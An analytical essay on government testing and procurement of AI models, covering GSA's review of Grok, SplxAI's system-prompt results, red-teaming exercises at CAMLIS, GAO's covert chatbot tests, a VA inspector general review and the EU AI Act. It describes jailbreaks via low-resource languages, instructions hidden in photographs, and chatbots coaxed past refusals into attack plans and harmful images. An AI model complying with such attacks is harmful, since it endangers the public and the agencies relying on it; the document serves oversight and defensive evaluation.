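In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic and pro-Hitler messages on X, Musk's social network. The posts came after a line telling it to "not shy away" from certain claims was apparently added to its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any user's message. GSA was already examining the model. In FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*, GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, said his staff tested each model without a system prompt to see its neutral behaviour, then with an ordinary one, and then with a "negative" one meant to bring out bad behaviour.

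The negative prompt was a sensible choice after July because it simulates a bad edit by a supplier or an intruder changing an agency's settings. GSA's new AI safety team ran the evaluations, and Whitman planned to take the results for Grok 3 and Grok 4 to a safety board together. GSA approves models by family, which saves work, but related versions can behave differently. In the cancer study, a reminder about ethics protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had no effect on Claude 3 Opus.

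In August, GSA opened USAi, a platform where federal staff can try AI models, without Grok. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* cites a Wired report that a planned price deal had collapsed because of the antisemitic posts. GSA replied that a model's absence did not reflect a final decision.

In September, GSA announced a deal giving any federal agency access to Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 42 cents until March 2027, with help from xAI's engineers. A GSA official told FedScoop, in *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*, that the safety team had tried to reproduce the reported problems in Grok 3 and Grok 4, tested for bias and looked for the root cause. The chief data officer's office then decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the team's guidelines. The official's account doesn't cover Grok 4 Fast, the cheaper model.

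This review had little independence. According to GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* (2025), the chief AI officer is also the chief data officer. The board that oversees the safety team includes the head or deputy head of the Federal Acquisition Service, the part of GSA that negotiates such deals. Buyers can offer a safety board useful knowledge, but they also want their deals to go through.

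The plan also exempts GSA from its own rules for high-impact AI when it evaluates a product only to decide whether to buy it. The exemption is reasonable, since nobody can test a use that doesn't exist yet, but it means Grok became available to every agency before anyone had to test it for a particular job.

### The internal warning and the Pentagon's decision

The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported in February that a GSA team studying AI had sent senior officials a much less favourable report. The report found that Grok's safety failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" and were not limited to unusual cases. Without added safeguards, Grok tended to do what users asked even when it shouldn't. The concerns reached GSA's head, Ed Forst, according to Futurism's *Dark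 Horse*.

Grok was also still missing from USAi, the free platform GSA had built for agencies to try models before buying them. People who spoke to the newspaper said this was largely for safety reasons. Officials had received orders to put xAI's logo on the site, but the site offered only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. Agencies could therefore buy Grok for 42 cents but couldn't try it there first.

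Josh Gruenbaum, who heads the Federal Acquisition Service, answered that GSA evaluates leading models rigorously and had "followed established procedures" with Grok. That may be true, but it doesn't address the finding. Musk and xAI gave the newspaper no comment. The closest either had come to a reply was after the July 2025 posts, when Musk conceded that Grok could be "too compliant to user prompts", according to Branch's *The Case for Suspending Grok’s Federal Deployment*. This is close to GSA's own diagnosis.

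The report and the September approval don't necessarily contradict each other. GSA's guidelines may require a protective system prompt, while the report's warning concerned Grok without one. But outsiders can't check this, because GSA appears to have published neither the guidelines nor the report. Public Citizen's *Coalition Urges OMB to Block Federal Adoption of xAI’s Grok* says the government has released no evaluation of the model.

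The Defense Department had also received several warnings about Grok. People familiar with the reviews told The Wall Street Journal that in November 2024 the National Security Agency had found security concerns in Grok that it did not find in some other models, including Claude. The department's AI office, CDAO, had declined to use Grok under the Biden administration, partly because xAI had done too little red-teaming. Matthew Johnson, the department's head of responsible AI, whose team had also circulated warnings, resigned in part because he felt that safety had become an afterthought.

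The department went ahead anyway, and its spokesman said it looked forward to deploying Grok "in the very near future". In March 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Hegseth whether the department had tested and evaluated Grok, and whether it had required xAI to fix the problems that GSA and the National Security Agency had found. *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* (Jamison, 2026) reports that by September Grok was on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. It was accredited to handle controlled unclassified information.

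Use of Grok has also spread among civilian agencies, including the Agriculture Department, the Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services. In spring 2026 the Agriculture Department backed xAI's application for FedRAMP High, the government's strictest security authorisation for ordinary cloud services. FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization* reports that the process involves more than 400 security controls and an outside assessment, and could take a couple of years. Such authorisations mainly concern how a service protects its data, so a model running on a very secure server could still follow malicious instructions written in a photograph.

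In late September, Musk shared a post claiming that Grok helps power America.gov, the government's new AI website. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok is now powering America.gov, the U.S. government's new AI hub* (2026) offers no evidence beyond the post. If the claim is right, members of the public could try to manipulate Grok directly, which would test it harder than use by federal staff. In November, FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reported that Grok was one of four chatbots that failed tests by congressional auditors.

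### Should testers judge a model bare or with safeguards?

GSA's phrase "unguarded configurations" raises a technical dispute about what a safety test should measure. The best public data come from SplxAI, a red-teaming company that ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against Grok 4 in July 2025. CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok’s newest model is a huge mistake* gives the test scores, where higher is better.

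| Model and system prompt | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 33% | 18% |
| Grok 4, none | 0.3% | 0.42% |
| Grok 4, basic | 90% | 98% |

A stricter prompt improved Grok's scores only slightly more. SplxAI wrote it with a prompt-hardening tool, and a company in this business benefits when prompts look important. The gap between the second and third rows is still far too big to dismiss.

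Agencies are supposed to add safeguards, which is a reason to judge the model with them in place. Under M-25-21, tests should reflect real-world outcomes, and an agency that always uses a good prompt will never see how the model behaves without one. Testing without safeguards can also mislead a buyer about how models rank. GPT-4o did better than Grok without a prompt, but CyberScoop gives no score for GPT-4o with one, so these figures don't show which would be safer in use.

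A model's willingness to follow requests is sometimes useful as well. Officials found Grok good at imitating an enemy in war games, according to The Wall Street Journal. A model that refused to plan an attack would be a poor opponent in such an exercise.

On the other side, GSA was approving a model for the whole government and couldn't know what prompt each office would write. Some might write none. If a share $b$ of offices use the bare model, and attacks succeed at a rate $f_0$ without a prompt and $f_1$ with one, the average success rate is

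$$b f_0 + (1-b) f_1$$

If SplxAI's safety scores are the share of attacks that failed, $f_0$ is about 99.6% and $f_1$ is 2%. If attackers target all offices equally, the 2% of offices with no prompt would account for about half of harmful answers, so a central buyer can't ignore even a few such offices.

Grok's score with the basic prompt probably also overstates how well it resists attacks. SplxAI ran its attacks against all three versions of Grok, and CyberScoop doesn't describe any that SplxAI redesigned to get around the basic prompt, as a determined attacker would. Even at the reported rate, an attacker who tried ten different attacks would probably succeed at least once.

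Safeguards in a system prompt are also easy to lose. A supplier can change its own instructions quickly, as Grok's behaviour in July 2025 suggests, and an administrator can delete a paragraph by mistake. Safeguards trained into the model are harder to remove by accident.

The best part of GSA's review is that it tests the model with bare, negative and ordinary prompts. The bare and negative prompts suit a decision about whether to offer a model to everyone, while the ordinary prompt is more relevant to an office with a specific use in mind. The difference between the scores shows how much of the safety depends on text that the office has to write and maintain. In SplxAI's tests of Grok, nearly all of the safety depended on such text.

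### No record of image tests

There appears to be no public record that GSA tested how Grok reads or edits images. The FedScoop reports mention performance, bias, hate speech and resistance to attack. GSA's coders were also working on a red-teaming tool called ViolentUTF, whose guide covers toxicity and misinformation from language models. GSA may have run image tests without announcing them, but an agency shouldn't assume it did.

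By January 2026, X users had been uploading ordinary photographs of women and girls and asking Grok to undress them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million nonconsensual sexualised images in a few days, including tens of thousands of images of children (Branch, 2026, *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma*). Days later, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would bring in Grok (Michigan Public, 2026, *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry*).

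Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He also argued that Grok makes images only when users ask, that "adversarial hacking" can produce unexpected results, and that the company fixes such bugs immediately. xAI restricted image tools to paying customers, and xAI and X both said they had added safeguards. Branch, of Public Citizen, replied that a system whose safeguards fail so predictably is not under control, and that agencies should suspend it until a full review is complete.

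Branch's argument is a strong criticism of xAI's own testing, since undressing a stranger in an image is an obvious misuse that any red team should have tried. It is weaker evidence about an office that uses Grok to summarise documents, because the failures were in image editing on a public product, and GSA's announcement of the price deal doesn't mention image editing. An agency should check whether its version can edit images and switch the feature off if staff don't need it.

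Image reading and image editing need separate tests. A VLM that reads a picture and writes text can fail by following instructions written in the picture, while an image editor can fail by producing a harmful picture. A protective system prompt may not prevent either failure. It might block a typed request but not the same words in a photograph, or apply to the chatbot but not to the separate software that generates images.

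GSA could extend its existing method with fairly little extra work. It could present each harmful request as typed text, as words inside a picture, and as text with a related photograph, and run all three versions under each of its three system prompts. With these nine conditions, 100 requests would need 900 runs. To test image editing, testers could use photographs of consenting adults and check that the system refuses to undress them. They can't test by producing sexual images of children, because making such images is a crime even for a tester.

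### USAi and the centre at NIST

GSA wants USAi to make this kind of comparison easier for other agencies. At its launch, GSA described it as a free evaluation suite where agencies can measure how different models perform, find their limits and track how staff use them. GSA's *AI in action* (2025) compares it to a test drive before a purchase. The launch announcement lists chat, writing code and summarising documents, and GSA's compliance plan adds evaluation for bias. Neither document mentions image tests or attacks.

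A free place to compare models helps small offices, but trying a model there mostly shows how it behaves when people want it to work. Usage figures have the same limit, because staff may like a model that is fast and agreeable, and GSA's team faulted Grok for being too agreeable.

In March 2026, GSA signed an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that evaluates leading models under agreements with their developers. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) says the centre will help agencies using USAi to assess performance, security and function in their real work. The plans include guidelines for testing models before deployment and tools for measuring them afterwards. This is the right aim because it extends evaluation beyond the model to the system around it. The announcement doesn't commit either body to publishing results.

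By October 2026 the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It began as the AI Safety Institute. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, describes the switch from "AI" to "SI" as an attempt to change the public story about the technology.

The centre's work with Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, illustrates what central testing does well. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Experts wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly; the best scored about 67%. Models usually answered questions even when they identified a possible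 harmful use.

Few agencies could have built such a test, and Scale keeps the questions secret, as NIST does with its AITE data. But the government chose chemistry because of national security concerns, so the results would be of little use to an office choosing a model to read scanned forms.

### The voluntary testing framework

A separate scheme covers the most powerful models before release. The Trump administration ended the previous administration's safety-testing requirements in January 2025, but changed course in 2026. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding ways to break into computers that the government saw it as a national security threat.

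In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) questions how voluntary it is. The order rules out any licensing requirement, but in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. After that, a developer may feel it has little choice but to cooperate.

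Critics also object to the secrecy. Tucker (2026) reported that by August lawmakers were attacking the administration's approach as "ad-hoc" while the White House worked with companies on undisclosed safety measures (*As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). In November, The Information reported that officials were still withholding details (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

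As with DARPA's SABER exercises, officials could keep the attacks and test questions secret but still publish the subjects tested, the model version, the number of attempts and whether the tests used images. Without those facts, a benefits office can't tell whether the government's testers looked at anything relevant to its work. They may well not have, since the scheme grew out of fears about hacking.

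### What a central result can settle

An Agriculture Department office might use Grok to estimate hail damage to corn from photographs that farmers send with insurance claims. A farmer might put a printed card in the field saying that an inspector has already confirmed a total loss. GSA's tests for hate speech would be almost irrelevant to this use, especially if the office's software accepts only a percentage from Grok.

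Poor scores, and scores for the model without a system prompt, would be more useful. If Grok obeys nearly every hostile instruction without a system prompt, as SplxAI found for Grok 4, the office knows that safety depends on the office's own prompt and software, and should focus its testing on those. If a central test showed that Grok also obeys text in photographs, the office could look for another model before spending anything. A poor central result can be enough to reject a model for a given job, but the office would still need to test the model further after a good one.

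That next test has to run the office's own photographs through the finished system, showing the same fields with no card, with a harmless card and with the false one. It also needs honest photographs taken in poor light, since a bad estimate could cost a farmer money even without an attacker. GSA can't supply those photographs or decide what error the office should accept.

GSA could still save the office a lot of work by publishing a short record for every model it offers. The record would give the exact version, the scores under all three system prompts, the number of attempts, and whether any test included an image.

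## A public red-teaming exercise and a covert audit

GSA's reviewers worked for the agency that was buying Grok, and GSA published little of what they found. Outsiders may be freer to report bad news, depending on how they got the job and who controls the results. In October 2024, volunteers at a security conference attacked four companies' AI systems with the companies' agreement. In spring 2026, GAO's auditors attacked four consumer chatbots without telling the companies. No public account of either test describes anyone giving a model an image, so the tests are useful here for their methods but add no evidence about image input.

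### Spoilers as practice

Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises AI evaluations, ran the conference exercise with a US government partner it hasn't named. It found its testers through an online contest held in September and October 2024 as part of NIST's ARIA pilot. Any adult living in the United States could enter. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled.

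The contestants tried to make three language models give away plots, suggest harmful food or invent travel facts. *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus et al., 2024) explains that these tasks stand in for more serious ones. A spoiler represents private or dangerous information, so the public can practise extracting secrets without handling real ones. However, suppliers train models hard to withhold dangerous information and have little reason to protect the ending of a TV series, so a model that leaks spoilers might still reliably withhold the contents of a case file.

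The pilot covered only English text. Testers didn't know which application they were attacking, and trained assessors decided whether an attack had worked. NIST counted a violation when an application released prohibited content or withheld permitted content, so a chatbot that refused every question would fail.

Annotators found even these simple rules hard to apply. Those who reached the question of whether a safeguard had failed answered yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times (15%). In NIST's calibrated figures, 49 of 267 judgements (18%) found a violation. The 18% isn't an attack success rate, because the annotated conversations included scripted questions and ordinary use as well as attacks.

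NIST also published example risk scores for three applications, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher is worse.

| Application | Scripted questions | Red-teaming | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, but within each row, a different kind of test gave the worst score. The meal planner did badly on a demanding script, where one prompt asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better". An agency that paid only for red-teaming would have missed the worst results for two of the three applications. The law firm Mintz (2024) quotes NIST's warning that red-teaming can't give direct insight into how a system works in regular use.

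### Two days at a security conference

Humane Intelligence invited the 30 highest scorers to CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security, in Arlington, Virginia. Choosing the winners of an open contest makes the group more skilled while keeping some variety. One invitee, who has a doctorate in the humanities, wrote in *Red Teaming 2* that people can often bypass the safeguards with ordinary language. But the contest rewarded skill at extracting spoilers and bad recipes from chatbots, which may not be the best preparation for attacking other kinds of software.

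The companies had applied to take part, so they were probably more confident in their products, or more interested in safety, than the average supplier. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises reporting by WIRED, names the four systems: Meta's Llama language model, the AI platform Anote, a security product from Robust Intelligence, and Synthesia's video avatar generator. At least one system answered questions by looking up passages in documents. Synthesia's product creates video from text, so the exercise tested video output, but a model that reads a scan or a drone photograph has different weaknesses.

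A valid finding was an output or behaviour that fell into one of six risk categories. The testers also had to judge whether NIST's list of generative AI risks, on which the exercise drew, was useful for red-teaming. They reportedly found some categories too vague. One covered unhealthy emotional bonds between people and AI tools, and two careful testers could easily disagree about when a bond with a friendly avatar becomes unhealthy.

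According to The Decoder, the testers found 139 new ways around the safeguards. For example, Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Four systems and six categories make 24 combinations, with an average of about six findings each. The published accounts don't show how the findings were spread across the combinations, so half of them could have had none.

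The organisers split the testers into two teams, which could have helped to measure coverage. Suppose both teams attack the same system independently, one finds $n_1$ faults, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ faults appear on both lists. A rough estimate of the total number of faults is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If one team found 40 faults and the other found 30, with 12 in common, the estimated total would be 100. Together they would have found 58, leaving about 42 undiscovered. The true number would probably be higher, because both teams tend to find the easy faults first. An agency that hires two small teams could make this calculation at almost no extra cost, provided the teams don't share notes until the end.

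### Counts without attempts

The 139 findings can't be turned into a rate, because no published account gives the number of attempts. In a contest that the UK AI Security Institute ran with the company Gray Swan, contestants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 language models working as agents and succeeded 62,000 times, a rate of about 3.4% (Gray Swan, 2025). That rate depends on the contestants as much as on the models. They had a month to learn what worked and repeat it, and they competed for $171,800 in prizes. A member of the public would probably succeed less often, and an expert more often.

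Humane Intelligence ran a third pilot in late 2024 with IMDA, the Singapore government body for media and digital technology. In half a day, 54 experts from nine countries tested four named language models for cultural stereotypes and collected 1,335 biased answers. More than 300 people also took part online. IMDA had asked the experts to behave like ordinary users, so the exercise was closer to a test of normal use than to red-teaming. It still produced failures easily, such as a biased answer to a question about which Korean province has the prettiest people.

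Two of the headline figures may reflect how the exercise was run as well as how the models behaved. Of the successful tests, 86.1% needed only one prompt, but the scoring encouraged single prompts because IMDA wanted material for automated benchmarks. Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the successes, but without the number of attempts in each language, readers can't tell whether the models failed more often in those languages or the experts tested them more. IMDA acknowledges that the testers' language skills affected the result and treats the findings as indicative.

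IMDA has since moved closer to what an agency would need. Its 2026 challenge tested whether AI applications leak data and had more than 80 participants from 14 countries (IMDA, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, 2026).

Kennedy and colleagues conclude that governments should run more public exercises. They argue that a company's own red team may know too much about the product, rely on the developer's definition of harm and have members with similar backgrounds. Public exercises add knowledge of local languages and customs, and they help small firms that can't afford their own testers. Llama's weaknesses in handling Marathi and Gujarati are a good example of what local knowledge can find. But several of the paper's contributors organised the exercises, and the paper doesn't compare a public team with an in-house one on the same system. That comparison would show whether a public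 team finds different faults or just more of the same ones.

### The report that stayed unpublished

The CAMLIS testers wrote up their results, but the report was never published. A participant confirmed this in *unofficial publication* (2025) and pointed to the timing, since Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. According to The Decoder, people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld the findings to avoid a conflict with the new administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

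The participant's account is good evidence that the report exists and that nobody released it. The reason it was not released is less certain because it comes from unnamed people. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too. Some work of this kind also continued under the new administration. NIST published its report on the ARIA pilot in November 2025 and a planning manual for similar evaluations in September 2026.

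Company representatives attended the exercise, so the four suppliers could learn about faults in their own products, but agencies thinking of buying those products couldn't. Outsiders also can't check whether the 139 methods were really new, how serious they were, or whether the suppliers addressed them. Kennedy and colleagues described the exercise's design a year later, but gave no count of findings and still didn't name the government partner.

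### Covert tests of four chatbots

GAO designed and ran its own tests at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) covers the four most-used AI platforms as of April 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Auditors wrote two scenarios with advice from experts: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and ran one test per platform.

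Each platform refused requests, removed information or suspended the account at some point. The auditors got round these safeguards with common techniques, and each platform produced a usable plan in under 12 hours. The auditors agreed with experts which parts of the plans they could safely check, then verified the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with the experts. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the experts included a bomb squad commander. GAO released the report on 18 November but left out the prompts, the working details and which platform produced which result.

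Testing in secret kept the companies from preparing and let the auditors use the same product as any other customer, with its filters and account checks in place. The audit therefore tested the whole system, whereas GSA had done part of its testing on models with their system prompts removed. The auditors also interviewed the companies, which helped them learn how the safeguards had responded.

A single success proves that a failure is possible but says very little about how often it happens. If a test like GAO's succeeds with probability $p$, one success in one test rules out only values of $p$ below 5%, at 95% confidence. If all four platforms had the same $p$, four successes out of four would require

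$$p^4 \ge 0.05, \quad \text{or} \quad p \ge 0.47$$

The platforms were different products tested on different tasks, so there is no good reason to assume a common rate. The design also doesn't allow a ranking, because a platform that produced a plan for one scenario might have resisted the other, and a second run might have gone differently.

GAO's Kevin Walsh told FedScoop that one company had sorted more than 300 of the auditors' prompts into roughly equal thirds: harmless answers, refusals, and redirections towards something safer. If each prompt had an independent 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, 300 prompts would produce at least one about 95% of the time, but they could easily miss a much lower rate.

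The company's three groups also imply that almost none of the answers were harmful, yet GAO's experts judged the resulting plan workable. The thirds may have been loosely rounded, with a few harmful answers being enough to make the plan work. Many answers may also have looked harmless separately but become dangerous when the auditors combined them. A judge model that scores one answer at a time would miss this, so testers should also have someone assess the whole conversation.

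All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the tests. They pointed to their policies, layers of protection and continual testing, and some noted that no technology can stop every misuse. Anthropic wrote that it "designs safeguards on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated". It also disputed the comparison between models, and that objection has some support because GAO used only two scenarios, with one run each. The claims of improvement may well be true, but GAO would have to repeat the tests to find out.

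GAO acknowledges that the information in the plans wasn't new but says the platforms assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. Measuring the time saved properly would require giving two groups the same task, one with a chatbot and the other with an ordinary search engine.

Walsh concluded that the companies are "not fully in the control" of their products. That fairly describes four successful attacks, but it doesn't show how an agency's own installation would behave, because the auditors tested only consumer platforms. The public accounts mention a map and a picture that the chatbots generated, but none describes auditors uploading an image to get around a safeguard.

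### An inspector general examines chat tools in hospitals

Auditors can also look at how an agency uses AI, which a test of a consumer product can't show. The Office of Inspector General (OIG) at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) investigates the department from within. In January 2026 it issued an early warning, VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), about the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs one of the largest hospital systems in the United States. VHA had given staff two chat tools that they could use with patient information, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, but had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks. The officials responsible for AI had introduced the tools for clinical use without coordinating with VA's centre for patient safety.

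The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June. Inspectors found 135 prompts that staff had shared in an internal app, and classed 79 as clinical. Of these, 56 were for writing clinical notes and 17 were for producing summaries. VA had classed another tool, which listens to appointments and drafts notes, as high-impact AI and tested it before use. It hadn't done so for the chat tools, although staff used them for much the same work.

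VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and left much of the responsibility to users. VA OIG rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that staff can copy into a medical record. FedScoop had listed VA among the agencies that met OMB's April 2026 deadline for high-impact AI. An agency can therefore satisfy the rule for every system on its list while its doctors use an untested system that it didn't list.

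Inspectors also searched VA's patient safety reports, which number about 180,000 a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence of safety, because the reporting form had no category for AI and VA had no way to identify notes that a chat tool had written. If a tool omitted a drug allergy and the patient had a reaction, staff would probably report it as a medication error.

To suggest how large the problem could be, the report cites an outside study of AI-written clinical notes. About 1.5% of its output was invented, and 44% of those inventions could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. If these are rates per sentence and the errors are independent, a note of 30 sentences has about an 18% chance of containing at least one serious invention:

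$$1-(1-0.015 \times 0.44)^{30} \approx 0.18$$

VA's own rate could be higher or lower. VA OIG's inspectors worked from documents and interviews, and didn't test the tools or examine how they handle images such as scans. Their review is good evidence about missing safeguards, but it doesn't show how often the tools fail.

In response to the January warning, VA added a patient safety representative to a committee that assesses AI and began work on an AI category for its incident reports. The department agreed with two of the inspectors' three recommendations and agreed in principle with the third, which was to define permitted clinical uses. It promises to assess the tools' performance and impact, but not until April 2027. An inspector general cannot order changes, so clinical staff may use the tools for more than a year after the first warning before those safeguards are in place.

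### What makes an auditor independent

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommended in its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* that outside testers have "sufficient access, independence, expertise, and resources." Independence depends largely on who appoints the auditor, who pays, what the auditor can see and who decides whether to publish. The three cases differ on nearly all of these points.

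| | CAMLIS exercise | GAO's covert tests | VA inspector general's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The organisers invited the top scorers of an open contest | A senator requested the work from Congress's own auditor | The president nominates the inspector general and the Senate confirms |
| Funding or backing | A nonprofit and an unnamed government partner | Congress | Congress |
| Access | Systems that their owners had volunteered | Consumer platforms, then company interviews | VA's documents, messages and officials |
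| Publication | No report of the findings | A public report without the dangerous details | An early warning, then a full report |

How auditors can be removed matters more than how they are appointed. GAO's head serves a single 15-year term, and the president can't dismiss them. A president can dismiss an inspector general, as Trump did with VA's Michael Missal and more than a dozen others in January 2025. VA OIG still published a critical review a year later, so dismissals don't silence an office completely, but they give the next inspector general a reason to be careful. The in-agency reviewers that OMB requires have even less protection, since they may work for the manager who wants the system.

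A similar problem arises when the audited party pays for the audit. A supplier that hires its own red team can choose a gentler one next year, and Europe's notified bodies, which check some products before sale, charge the manufacturers they assess. An agency can reduce the pressure on testers to be lenient by paying for the test itself, or by having the supplier pay into a fund while someone else picks the testers.

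VA's inspectors used Copilot Chat, one of the two tools whose risks they were reviewing, to help them go through interview transcripts and documents. They disclosed this and checked the output against the originals, and there is no sign that it affected their findings. Still, using another tool would have avoided any question about their independence from the product.

Access is of little use without the skills to exploit it. The January memorandum's team listed qualifications in psychology, social work, law and medicine, which suit a review of whether a hospital has safeguards but are hardly enough for attacking a VLM. GAO's testers, by contrast, could attack the platforms but had no access to their internals.

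The CAMLIS testers most lacked the right to publish. An agency could grant that right before the work starts, with a contract that lets testers release their report after, say, 90 days. The delay would give the agency time to correct mistakes and the supplier time to fix faults, but neither could stop publication. Testers would leave out working attacks, as GAO did. VA OIG set a good model when it sent VHA a draft, then printed the department's reply beside its own findings.

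An inspector general could go further and run covert tests with pictures. If a hospital's chat tool accepts photographs, inspectors could pose as staff and upload photographs of letters about invented patients, each with a drug allergy. Some letters would include a faint instruction to omit the allergy, some would include faint harmless text, and the rest would have no added text. One senior official outside the AI team would know about the test, so that no false note reached a real patient's record. If the summaries omitted the allergy for 12 of 100 letters with the hostile text and 2 of 100 with the harmless text, the inspectors could estimate the attack's effect, which they couldn't do from single runs like GAO's.

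## The EU AI Act's checks on public-sector systems

VA's inspectors found the missing safeguards only after clinical staff had started using the chat tools. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a check before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use. But for most public-sector systems, the developer does this check itself. These duties now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The Act covers AI in general and has no separate rules for VLMs.

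### Which public uses are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a system's intended purpose as decisive, so a system can be high-risk even if a person remains involved. The table shows how this could work for image models. The migration examples come from the Commission, and the others are inferences from the Act's wording.

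| Area | High-risk use | Use outside the list |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Searching a crowd for faces on a watch list | Confirming that people match their own passport photos |
| Law enforcement | Judging whether a photograph is reliable evidence | Finding lost property in a police store |
| Migration | Spotting people near a land border so that a patrol can stop them | Spotting people in distress at sea, only to rescue them |
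| Benefits | Reading payslips to decide who qualifies | Mapping flooded streets for repair crews |

The two migration systems could use the same model and the same camera. A VLM that describes cancer scans would instead come under the Act through the law on medical devices. Planning permission isn't on the list, so an EU council could probably use a tool like the English householder assistant without having to meet these duties. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

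### A document checker at an asylum office

If an asylum office wants a VLM to help examine photographs of passports and birth certificates, whether the system is high-risk depends on its specific task. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* treats software that only sorts a case file into categories such as "identity documents" as exempt, because this is a narrow procedural task. Neutral summaries and translations of interviews are also exempt, as preparatory work. Transcribing the text of a birth certificate would probably be exempt for the same reason.

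A system that looks for altered photos, the wrong ink or copied signatures is high-risk when the check is a step in deciding who gets protection. Point 7(c) of Annex III covers the examination of asylum, visa and residence applications, and expressly includes assessments of evidence. The exception for "the verification of travel documents" applies only to point 7(d), on detecting and identifying people. The same system could therefore be high-risk when used in an asylum office but fall outside the list when used at a passport gate.

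A VLM used to transcribe documents can easily end up assessing them too. Adding "note anything suspicious" to the prompt could turn an exempt transcription system into a high-risk one, and a conversational model might comment on an odd stamp without being asked. Plain transcription can also do serious harm. In late 2027, misreading a birth year of 2010 as 2006 could cause a 17-year-old to be recorded as 21 and lose the protections for children.

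A company that claims an exemption must record its reasons before sale, and it must also register the system. Regulators can ask to see the reasons. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, removed the summary of those reasons from the registration form. The public can't see the register entries for asylum systems anyway.

Under the Act, the provider is the organisation that develops a system and puts its name on it, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. If the office buys a finished document checker, the seller is the provider. But if the office takes a general chatbot and sets it up to examine documents, Article 25 makes the office the provider, with all of a provider's duties.

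In that case, the amended article requires the chatbot's supplier to share documentation and known failures with the office and give it technical access for testing. The supplier doesn't owe this help if it has clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one. A line in the terms of service could be enough to specify this, and the office would then be responsible for a model it has no right to examine.

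### What Article 15 requires

Under Article 15, a high-risk system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The provider must also protect it against people who try to change its outputs. The European Commission's *Article 15* lists attacks to prevent, including poisoned data and models, breaches of confidentiality, and adversarial examples, which the Act describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

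That wording is broad enough to cover both calculated pixel changes and a faint line of text on a photographed birth certificate. An applicant, or a forger who sold the document, has a motive to try either. But providers must take measures against such inputs only "where appropriate", and the duty concerns attacks by "unauthorised third parties". The better reading is that applicants who manipulate the model are unauthorised, although a provider could argue that they are authorised because they are allowed to submit photographs.

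In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) examine legal shortcomings in Article 15 and try to connect its terms with machine-learning research. The terms matter to buyers because researchers often use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and attacks, while Article 15 deals with attacks under cybersecurity. An office that orders a "robustness test" might get results for blurred scans but not for doctored ones.

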